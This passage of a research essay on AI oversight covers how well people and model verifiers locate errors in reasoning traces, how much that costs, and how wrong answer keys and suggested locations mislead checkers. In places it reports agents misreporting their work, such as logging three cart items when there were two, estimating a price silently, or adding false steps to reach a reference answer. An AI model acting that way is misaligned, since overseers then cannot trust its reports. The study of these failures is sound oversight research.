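| 99% | 8 | 99 | 4 | 7 | −3 |

When the model's accuracy is 50%, about nine in ten of the checker's flags are correct, but at 99% accuracy only about one in 13 is. To break even, the checker would have to pass about 95% of right answers at 99% accuracy and about 99.5% at 99.9% accuracy. Each tenfold drop in the model's error rate requires roughly a tenfold drop in the checker's rate of false flags.

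Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found that checking helped most where models were often wrong. Their verifier checks the chemical facts in a model's trace against databases and supplies the right value when a check fails. Across four models, it cut the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Nearly all the gain came from DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, which had been wrong 20% and 46% of the time. GPT-5.5 had been wrong only 1% of the time, so it had almost no room to improve. On physical constants, which frontier models nearly always get right, the corrections did slightly more harm than good.

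An overseer can also use the break-even rule to decide which answers to repair. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions about company finances, scoring each answer by the facts it had to contain. On one of the paper's three question sets, repairing every answer recovered 6.8% of the missing or wrong facts and damaged 8.1% of the correct ones, so repair was worthwhile only when more than about 54% of an answer's facts were missing or wrong. The paper's system estimates that share first and leaves the answer alone if it is below the threshold. It also shows the model where to look and restricts what it may change.

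These restrictions mattered at least as much as the decision whether to repair. With one model on 135 questions, the full system scored 35.6%. It scored 30.4% when it always attempted a repair, 28.9% without the pointer to the relevant place, and 27.4% when the model could rewrite the whole answer. With another model on 1,147 questions, removing the pointer lowered the score by 2.7 points. Knowing the location can therefore raise *g* and lower *l* at once, a benefit the formulas don't show.

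### The cost of searching a single trace

Suppose a trace has 100 steps, the checker already knows that it contains an error, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step. Reading in order and stopping at the first false step takes about 50 checks on average. (A sound trace takes all 100, which is one reason to get a cheap verdict first.)

A shortlist can shorten the search considerably. Suppose a tool names five suspect steps out of 100, and the first error is among them 70% of the time. The checker examines all five and, if the error isn't there, reads the remaining 95 in order, which takes about 48 more checks on average. The overall average is 5 + 0.3 × 48, or just under 20 checks. Even a shortlist that contained the error only 30% of the time would bring the average down to about 39.

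These savings depend on the checker noticing when the error isn't on the shortlist. A checker who assumes that one of the five steps must be wrong will sometimes blame a sound one, and the model will then rewrite from the wrong place. If nobody has established that the trace contains an error, a checker who finds all five steps sound can also wrongly conclude that the whole trace is correct.

A 70% hit rate is plausible, at least for a related task. When an answer had left something out, Guo and colleagues' system placed a passage containing the missing fact among its top three suggestions 72.8% of the time on one question set and 52.4% on another. Random ranking did so 46.9% and 20.1% of the time. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* applies this kind of shortlisting to reasoning steps. Its shortlist always includes the step its detector picked as the first error, even if the separate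 ranking leaves it out.

However, the number of checks understates the work of checking a shortlist of steps, because a checker may be unable to judge step 60 without knowing what the earlier steps established. Yeadon and colleagues report that locating the first error in the physics solutions they studied took a close reading of the whole trace.

Binary search saves a checker effort only if there is a way to test the opening steps without reading them, or if somebody else narrows the range, as in debate schemes where two opposed models narrow their dispute to one step for a judge. To search 100 steps, the checker tests whether the first 50 contain an error, then searches the first half if they do and the second half if they don't. Halving the range each time locates one step in about seven tests. But a person can carry out the first test only by reading up to 50 steps, and a careful reader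 who finds an error there has already located it.

### Testing a prefix by completing it

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, an algorithm that searches a faulty solution by testing its prefixes automatically. Luo, Liu and colleagues needed step labels to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

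1. It cuts the solution in the middle and has a model complete the first half eight times.
2. It compares the eight final answers with the known correct answer.
3. If at least one is correct, it treats the first half as clean and searches the second half. If none is, it searches the first half.
4. It repeats the test on ever smaller pieces until it has narrowed the error down to one step.

Binary search takes about 56 completions to locate an error in a 100-step trace, while testing every step takes 800. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000. Some of that 75-fold gain comes from reusing completions in later searches.

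No person has to read anything, but the algorithm needs the correct answer. It can therefore label errors in solved problems for training, but it cannot help an overseer with a question whose answer nobody knows.

The test can also mislead, because it measures whether a particular model can still reach the right answer, not whether the steps so far are right. If a model succeeds 10% of the time from a given prefix, and the test requires at least one of eight completions to succeed, the prefix passes 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). The pass rate is the same whether the prefix is correct and the problem is hard, or the prefix contains an error that the model sometimes fixes.

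*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such tests with human labels, using four open-weight models to write the completions. A model that seldom solved a question tended to fail even from an error-free prefix, so the test placed the error too early. A stronger model could repair the first error and fail only after several more, so the test placed the error too late. On questions the models usually solved, the wrong locations tended to be close to the true ones, so a person could correct many of them by reading a few neighbouring steps, starting with the earlier ones.

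Treating a single successful completion as proof that a prefix is free of errors is especially risky. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that when very few completions succeed, the successes usually happen for incidental reasons, such as a later self-correction. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), models that habitually reconsider their own work make the problem worse. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Alibaba kept only the solutions for which the completion test and a model acting as judge agreed on the error's location, about 40% of their data.

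In a binary search, one misleading test can send the search into the wrong half, and later tests can't correct the mistake. If each of seven tests is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right only 70% of the time. Testing every step avoids this but takes a lot of computation. *Beyond the First Error* reports using about 23,040 GPU hours for nearly a million steps with eight completions each, or about 83 seconds of GPU time per step.

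### What to do with an hour of expert time

An expert can spend an hour giving verdicts, locating errors or writing corrections. At the pace of the *ProofVerifier* undergraduates, an expert would give nine or ten verdicts in that hour. Locating errors can be much slower. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the decisive mistake in 184 logs of failed work by teams of AI agents. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, even though the experts already knew that every log was a failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used. Some of the time also went on naming the agent responsible and explaining the mistake. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), labelling the steps of solutions to very hard mathematics problems took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review.

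A rough calculation shows when locating an error is worth the expert's time. It assumes that half of all traces are wrong, that a verdict or a re-check takes six minutes, and that a separate search for the error takes 27 minutes. The expert must then judge two traces, on average, to find a wrong one, and must re-check each repair. The repair rates are the object-tracking figures, 20% when the trace is cut at a random step and 44% when it is cut at the true error.

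| What the expert provides | Minutes per wrong trace | Share repaired | Minutes per successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict only; the program cuts at random | 18 | 20% | 88 |
| A verdict, then a separate search for the error | 45 | 44% | 102 |
| A verdict that already identifies the error | 18 | 44% | 41 |

The inputs come from proofs, agent logs and puzzles, so the exact totals mean little. But they show that the value of locating an error depends on how much work it adds to reaching the verdict. Here a separate search beats random cuts only if it takes less than about 21 minutes. If the expert finds the error while reaching the verdict, as often happens when a solution has no easily checked answer, locating it takes no extra time and more than halves the expert time needed for a repair.

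When an answer key or an automatic test can check the model's answers, the model can keep retrying without an expert. Having an expert locate the error must then be worth more than the extra computing time for those retries. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible where nobody can check the answer without reading the argument.

Writing a correction takes longer than marking where the error is, but it can achieve more. Li, Song and colleagues cut traces at the earliest error and measured success rates of 18% with a correction and 10% without. At those rates, writing a correction yields more successes per hour of expert time if it adds less than 80% to the time the expert spends on the trace, or about 14 minutes for the expert in the last row of the table. But those rates average over GPQA-Diamond and HLE, and corrections helped far more on GPQA-Diamond, so an expert should save them for problems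 that the model could finish once the error is fixed.

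## How accurately people and models locate the first error

If an expert names the wrong step, the search is wasted and the model rewrites from the wrong place. Premise 2 holds that models locate errors badly, and Premise 3 that an outside verifier can locate them more reliably. Results on the 2023 puzzles supported both. The best model was right on about half the traces, while Tyen and colleagues' annotators scored between 0.979 and 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agree far less on harder material, so it is difficult to measure how well a model does there.

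### Where physicists place the error

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered the same 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. The errors are the models' own rather than planted.

In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 other solutions. Pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. In discussion, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it.

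Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions in the main set for the first error. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the challenges and both sets of labels. When the physicists and the debating models both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side each label came from. The answer key is careful, but for 42 solutions it depends on one physicist's judgement.

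### How eight models did on the same solutions

Eight models, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5, then acted as verifiers. Each read the whole solution and named the first false step, if it found one. They did this once without the correct answer and once with both the correct answer and a warning that faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer. The table gives the average results for the 107 solutions that contained an error.

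| Where the verifier placed the first error | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the true step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| At the true step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| After the true step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Nowhere | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When the verifiers knew the answer, they caught many errors they had previously missed, but flags placed after the first error increased slightly more than flags placed exactly on it. A verifier that works backwards from a wrong conclusion would produce this pattern, although Yeadon and colleagues did not test this. Detection improved more than localization, with average balanced accuracy rising from 0.637 to 0.796.

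The averages don't show the large differences between models. When it wasn't given the answer, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all solutions, sound or not, so a flag from it was almost no evidence of an error.

The 43.4% figure for physicists measures agreement between two people on 18 pilot solutions, while the 26.1% figure for models measures agreement with a settled label on a different set. The two figures therefore don't show that physicists do better than models. The study supports Premise 2 for most of these models, but it doesn't establish Premise 3, because no physicist took the same test as the models.

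### Right answers with a false step

Of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, eight had that step in an exploratory branch or repaired it later. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the result. In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The answer is right, but the reason is that the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

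Telling the verifiers the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. The share they flagged among these 24 solutions fell by 8.3 points, which could be chance. Among solutions with right answers, the verifiers' balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the correct answer and 0.597 with it. So most of the apparent improvement in checking came from comparing each solution's final answer with the correct one.

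### When the verifier has the wrong answer in mind

Yeadon and colleagues tested this directly on seven of the verifiers. They kept the solutions the same and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

In the first test, researchers gave verifiers 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as correct. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. The false answers led verifiers to pass solutions even when they could find the errors. In 177 cases, a verifier had identified the exact faulty step when given no answer. Verifiers passed the solution in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 (55.4%) when given the false one.

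Then they took 50 sound solutions and told the verifier that another model's wrong answer was correct. The flag rate rose by 58.0 points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the verifier blamed a sound step in the middle of the reasoning instead of reporting that the conclusion didn't match the answer it was given.

Stronger verifiers were no less likely to be misled by a wrong reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer solutions when it was given no reference answer, but only 19.2% when the solutions' own wrong answers were presented as correct. Some deference is reasonable, since a trustworthy answer key is evidence about whether a solution contains an error, but it isn't evidence that a particular sound step is false.

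False answer keys are common enough for this to matter outside the laboratory. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found faulty material in all six physics benchmarks it audited. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's score from 33.35% to 43.3%. An expected answer can also come from a less formal source, such as a vote among several runs of the same model. If the runs share a mistake, the winning answer contains it, and a verifier who knows that answer is in the same position as the verifiers in the first experiment.

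The practical remedy is to have the verifier commit to a location for the error before seeing any answer. Verifiers that did this and could revise after seeing the true answer named the exact step 41.8% of the time, the best result in the study. However, seeing the answer still led them to withdraw some correct flags on solutions with right answers. These results come from models, and it is an open question whether a physicist who expects a certain result makes the same mistakes, though I'd be surprised if people avoided them.

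### Checking against a worked solution

A full worked solution gives a verifier much more information than the final answer alone. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect solutions to math problems, 1,002 at grade-school level and 2,077 at a more advanced level. The models had to identify the first error, with or without a correct worked solution for comparison.

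With a reference solution, the best model, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which was built for tutoring, improved from 54.9% to 64.1% on the easier set and from 42.5% to 49.7% on the harder one. That is a small gain, considering that the verifier no longer had to solve the problem itself. Comparing solutions is still difficult because two solutions to the same problem often take different steps. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the reference takes three steps and never uses one. The verifier must work out which steps correspond before it can compare them.

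Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the student's solution, using the reference to correct it while keeping the student's method. With this rewrite, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the easier set rose to 61.3%, from 42.5% with no solution and 49.5% with the original reference. Qwen2.5-72B-Math's accuracy fell from 45.0% with no solution to 30.4% with the reference and 19.1% with its own rewrite, barely above the 18.3% expected from picking steps at random. Its rewrites often kept the student's first error and added more false deductions later to arrive at the reference answer. In one such case, the model could solve the same step correctly when working alone.

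A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to locate the error in someone else's attempt. The type of error mattered more. When the error came from misreading the question, models placed it much too late in the solution, presumably because each later step looks sensible if one accepts the misreading.

These models are old by now, but a much stronger one still shows a gap between solving and checking. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 makes relatively few reasoning errors when it writes proofs but overlooks many when it checks proofs.

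### Naming the flaw that experts found

A verifier may report an error in a flawed solution without having found the actual flaw. Recchia and colleagues tested for this by asking each model for a verdict and an explanation, then having another model judge whether the explanation matched an expert's account of the flaw. The table compares the verdict and explanation results for flawed solutions only.

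| Material | Verifier | Judged the solution flawed | Named the experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| Graduate-level science | o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| University-level theorems | GPT-4o | 82.2% | 52.2% |
| University-level theorems | o3-mini | 98.9% | 74.7% |
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | GPT-4o | 47.8% | 30.2% |
| Medical diagnosis and treatment | o3-mini | 78.1% | 66.2% |
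| Medical diagnosis and treatment | One clinician | 44.4% | 34.4% |

In science, the errors were planted, and experts had reworked most of them to fool a non-expert. In medicine, GPT-4 made the errors itself, on questions chosen because it tended to get them wrong.

The medical result counts against Premise 3, at least if the outside verifier is a single doctor. The clinicians who wrote the annotations could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, but other clinicians often disagreed with them. A small model from early 2025 matched the annotations almost twice as often as another clinician did. The human did better on arguments about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, where an expert named 86.7% of the errors and the best model named 71.5%.

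People and models were about equally bad at finding the flaw in arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program through faulty reasoning. When the verdict was wrong, the best model and a human programmer each named the flaw about 60% of the time. When it was right, the best model named the flaw 23.6% of the time and the programmers 26.4%. Part of that drop may come from ambiguity about what the flaw was, since in most cases only one of the two annotators had found one.

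### Scores on step-level benchmarks

ProcessBench, the usual test for locating first errors in mathematics, contains both faulty and sound solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) separates three ways a verifier can fail on it: accepting a faulty solution, rejecting a sound one, or identifying the wrong step in a faulty one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions whose first error the verifier identifies exactly and the share of sound solutions it accepts. It stays low if either share is low, so a verifier cannot score well by flagging everything or nothing.

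*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 75.8 for its own 14-billion-parameter verifier, 61.9 for GPT-4o, and 87.9 for o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. o1-mini located the first error in 88.9% of faulty grade-school solutions and in 74.8% of those from the hardest part of the test. Premise 2 therefore largely no longer holds for mathematics of this kind.

The same paper tests how hiding later steps affects a verifier. With later steps hidden, the verifier located 49.2% of first errors and named the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. With later steps visible, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases, mainly because it stopped treating useful detours as errors. Yeadon and colleagues also found that exact matches fell from 26.1% to 19.6% when they revealed one step at a time, though they changed several other things at once. These results suggest that a verifier should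 read to the end before naming a step, although seeing the conclusion can mislead it.

Models again struggle to locate the first error when solutions are harder. *Hard2Verify* uses solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for more than a short final answer. Its annotators graded 1,860 steps with access to the official solutions. As a verifier, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% at judging whether a solution was fully correct, but 70.6% at locating the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.7% to 52.5%. A specialised verifier that had led ProcessBench with a score of 78.3 scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak verifiers failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct, which suggests that they could not follow the argument well enough to spot errors.

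Those scores are from October 2025, and today's leading models would presumably do better, but the solutions that need checking now also come from stronger models. *Hard2Verify* uses solutions from stronger models than ProcessBench does, and the next test will probably use solutions from stronger models still.

Human labels are also still hard to replace when training such verifiers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a verifier trained on automatically generated substitutes for step labels.

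### Working out which steps are false from the answer

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) look for the set of true-or-false labels for the reasoning steps that best fits the known answer, instead of asking a model which steps are false. Their paper, *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Let *x* be the question, *z* the trace and *y*\* the correct answer. Let *v* be a list with one label for each step, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each list gets the score

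*R*(*v*) = *P*(*v*, *y*\* | *x*, *z*)

Veracity Search scores a list of step labels by the probability that a language model would write that list after the trace and then write the correct answer. The assumption is that the model will assign the correct answer a higher probability after reading accurate labels, even if it would have produced poor labels when asked for them. With two possible labels per step, a 13-step trace has 8,192 possible lists, so the method does not try them all.

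1. It builds a first list by going through the steps in order and giving each the label with the higher score.
2. It picks a step at random and flips its label.
3. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger. This stops the search from getting stuck on a list that no single flip can improve.
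4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 200 rounds in the main experiments, becoming less willing to accept a lower score as it goes.

Kim and colleagues tested this method with four small models on traces in which they had made about half the statements false. They compared it with several ways of prompting the same model for labels, which also gave it the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of labels that were right. Guessing gets about 50%.

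| Task | Best prompting method | Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|
| Logic with invented terms | 54–69% | 91–96% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 57–70% | 61–75% |
| Common sense | 51–70% | 84–94% |

The gain is large except in mathematics. In the logic task, a false statement is a true one with a "not" added or removed, so flagging the statement also corrects it. In arithmetic, the model has to redo a calculation before it can judge the steps that depend on the result. Although 95% of labels are right, all 13 labels in a long trace would be right only about half the time if labelling errors were independent.

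Like OmegaPRM, the search needs the correct answer, so Kim and colleagues ran it on 5,000 logic problems and trained a model to predict the resulting labels without seeing the answer. The larger version still got about 95% of labels right on proofs longer than any it had trained on. Reversing the statements it flagged raised the share of correct answers on those proofs from 52% to 81%, whereas using labels from ordinary prompting lowered it to 46%.

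Most of these results come from traces with artificial errors scattered at random. Preliminary tests on real errors, which carry forward into later steps, were encouraging but showed smaller gains in final answers. The search also has the weakness that Yeadon and colleagues found. It rewards labels that make the supplied answer likely, so a wrong answer would bias it towards labelling true steps false.

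### What a disputed location is worth

Some of the low scores come from disputed labels. On the 19 physics solutions where the labels from the physicists, the debating models and the final key all matched, verifiers found the labelled step 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it. These errors were probably clearer than the rest, so the figures can't be used as corrected scores for the whole set. The verifiers' other flags were not near misses, since counting a neighbouring step as correct raised their scores by less than it would have for a verifier that flagged steps at random.

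Backtracking does not need an exact location. A cut that comes too early makes the model rewrite some sound steps, but one that comes too late leaves the error in the prefix, and Samanta and colleagues found that repairs were then much less likely to succeed. Verifiers in the physics study gave a usable location, meaning one at or before the true step, for 40.8% of faulty solutions when they did not have the answer and 48.9% when they did. With the answer, they flagged more solutions, but the share of flagged solutions with a usable location fell from 66% to 59%.

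When two experts place the first error at different steps of a solution known to be wrong, the program should cut at the earlier step. With only one expert, cutting one step before the marked one is a low-effort precaution, since annotators in the pilot often differed by a single step.

When the answer may be right, it would be better for the expert to write down what is false about the step than to have the model backtrack. Someone else can then check the claim and decide whether anything depends on the step. In 22 of the 24 physics solutions with a right answer and a false step, the false step did no damage, and backtracking to remove it would put the answer at risk.

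## Directing human attention to the steps that need it

An expert looking for the first false step spends most of the time reading sound ones. A model can do much of that reading first and propose a few suspicious regions. A person then confirms, moves or rejects each one, checking only a handful of steps, and the confirmed location goes to the model that wrote the trace. This saves time only if people recognise an error when a tool points to it, and it is safe only if they can still reject a bad suggestion. Experiments give some reason to doubt that people can do either.

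### Screening a long trace before a person reads it

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the first two stages of such a pipeline to label 1,243 failed runs by search agents, which answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. A run averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a short novel. Around three quarters of that text was search results and web pages. It would have taken too long for people to read every run in full, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the runs first.

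1. The screening model receives the question, the agent's answer, the correct answer and the whole run. It proposes a few regions where the error may lie, with a short reason and a type of error for each.
2. An annotator checks each region against the run, and can change its boundaries, move the error to an earlier decision, replace the type or discard the proposal.
3. The annotator traces the final answer back through the claims and sources behind it, then reads forward to find the first harmful decision.
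4. The annotator records that step, the range of neighbouring steps that would be equally defensible, the type of error, an explanation and instructions for a repair.

The range averaged 4.3 messages, which allows for the kind of disagreement over exact steps that physicists showed.

In one run, the question asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes. Early on, the agent notes that 1729 is a sum of two cubes in two ways but cannot be the answer because it is not itself a cube. Somewhere in the 43 messages, it drops that requirement, and it answers 1729. A reader taken to the step where the requirement was dropped could spot the problem quickly, while a reader starting at the top would have to keep the requirement in mind throughout.

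It matters that the annotator can move a proposal, because models often misplace errors in such runs. The best automatic system that Liang and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5.5, named the annotated step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the accepted range in 58.7%. Its task was harder than the screening model's because it did not see the correct answer. It is unclear how much the screening helped or misled the annotators, because each run had only one annotator, who saw the suggestions while working.

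Liang and colleagues tested the last stage, sending the error's location back to the agent, using only steps that a model had picked and no person had confirmed. The table shows the share of failed runs that two agents corrected on a new set of questions.

| What the agent did | Kimi-K2.6 | Quest-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Started again from the question | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Resumed at the suspected step, with a general hint to reconsider | 5.6% | 4.7% |
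| Resumed at the suspected step, with specific repair instructions | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Resuming at the suspected step with only a general hint was no better than starting again. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the resumed run keeping the text that led to the failure, which a fresh start discards. Resuming might work better if a person has confirmed the location, but these results favour passing on the annotator's explanation along with the step.

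### Seeing the faulty step without recognising the fault

How much time a shortlist saves depends on whether checkers can see what is wrong with the faulty step when they reach it. Research on debugging gives reason to doubt that they will. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) tested a tool that compares which lines of a program run in failing and passing tests, then ranks the lines by how suspicious they look. In the main experiment, 24 graduate students spent up to half an hour on each of two bugs. They had the ranked list for one bug and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

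According to the logs, ten students clicked on the faulty line. Only one stopped using the tool at that point, and the other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. Those nine had reached the right line but did not yet understand the problem.

A better ranking didn't help much either. In a follow-up with ten more students, Parnin and Orso moved the faulty line of the harder bug up from 83rd place to 16th for one group, and the faulty line of the easier bug down from 7th to 35th. Neither change had a significant effect on completion times, though only a large effect would have been detectable in groups this small. Four students made up for the worse ranking by starting from a different line in the same function, so being pointed to the right function was enough for them.

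The list did help with the easier bug, which was in a version of the game Tetris. Among the students who solved both bugs, those who had the list for the easier one fixed it in 8 minutes 51 seconds on average, compared with 14 minutes 28 seconds for those without it. The list gave no advantage on the harder bug. Several students without the list also made the visible failure go away without correcting its cause, but nobody using the list made this mistake.

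Many students wanted the debugging tool to explain why it listed a line, and some abandoned it after too many false leads. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* points out that users lost confidence after a certain number of lines, whatever the size of the program. If reviewers of reasoning behave the same way, a list of suspect steps has to stay short even when the trace is long. A step written in words is probably easier to judge than a line of code, though reviewers still need to see its context.

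### Making a trace easier to check

Explanations and better navigation are the obvious remedies. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried them in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows its user a log of its actions with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though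 the cart held only two.

The second study compared three handmade summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. This ranking is tentative because each format came with different tasks and people spent longest on the specification. The participants' written explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible page without showing that the agent misread it.

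For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the results were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
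| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose by two correct judgements out of 48. The time saved was a larger effect, about 0.65 standard deviations, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 1.54 to a loss of 0.12. Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. On this evidence, the interface probably helped people find errors faster and made them more confident when they missed one, without noticeably improving their accuracy.

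One likely reason is that the interface relied on the agent's own log, showing a green tick whenever the log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. The highlights therefore led readers to the evidence the agent had used, not to steps that an independent checker had flagged. The screening model in *SearchAuditor* looks for doubtful steps, so its suggestions might improve accuracy more.

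Neither kind of pointer helps much when something is missing from a trace. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search was complete. Liang and colleagues attributed 22.8% of their failed runs to evidence that the agent never looked for. An annotator can still mark the decision that left the evidence out, but only after working out what the agent should have done.

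### How a suggestion steers the person who checks it

None of these experiments measured whether a wrong suggested location draws a reader away from the true one. The closest evidence concerns suggested answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants made a first guess, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

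Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by adopting its answer every time. They also moved towards its answer when it was wrong, though by about half as much as when it was right (0.80 versus 1.51 on a log-odds scale). In a second study, people became more confident in a model's long answers after researching the claims online, even when the answers were wrong.

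In the first study, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to follow the model, and they were more often right on the questions it had got wrong. That last result comes from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned.

A suggested location could have a similar effect. An annotator who is told that step 40 looks wrong will look for faults there, may well find something to object to, and has little reason to recheck step 12. The screening model could instead argue that there is an error in each of two or more regions, and also make the best case that the trace is sound. An overseer can measure the problem by withholding suggestions on a random share of traces and planting a few false ones on others. If annotators confirm the planted locations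 about as often as the real ones, their confirmations carry no information.

The screening model's own judgement can also shift with what it reads. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, while the accompanying account of how an assistant had reached it grew from nothing to a detailed story of checking every criterion. These accounts were templates written for the experiment. The analysis separates how well a reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work, *d*′, from how ready it is to reject, *c*. If *H* is the share of flawed recommendations that it rejects and *F* the share of sound ones, then

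*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A more negative *c* means a greater readiness to reject.

The models rejected 99% of the flawed recommendations and 39% of the sound ones when they had no account to read. They rejected all of the flawed ones and 60% of the sound ones when they read the most elaborate account. Their ability to tell flawed recommendations from sound ones hardly changed (*d*′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), but their bias toward rejecting grew (*c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58). Most of the shift came from three open-weight models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

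This is the opposite of what happened to people in the agent studies, who accepted wrong results because the process looked reasonable. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The restaurant reviews also always showed the evidence that exposed each error, so the result may not extend to subtle errors. Still, a long trace full of assurances could make a susceptible screening model flag more correct steps as wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising such accounts before the reviewer sees them. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described also cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds.

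### One misjudged step and 18 false flags

False flags increase when a tool treats every step that depends on a suspect step as suspect too. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a program that maps which steps of a trace depend on which others and marks suspected errors in red. It checks factual claims against web searches. For logical steps, a model translates the step and its premises into formal statements, and a solver tests whether the step follows.

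Chen and colleagues evaluated ReasonDiag on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. It found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept more false flags in order to find more errors, because a missed error leaves the user to search the whole trace, while a false flag adds an item to a much shorter list.

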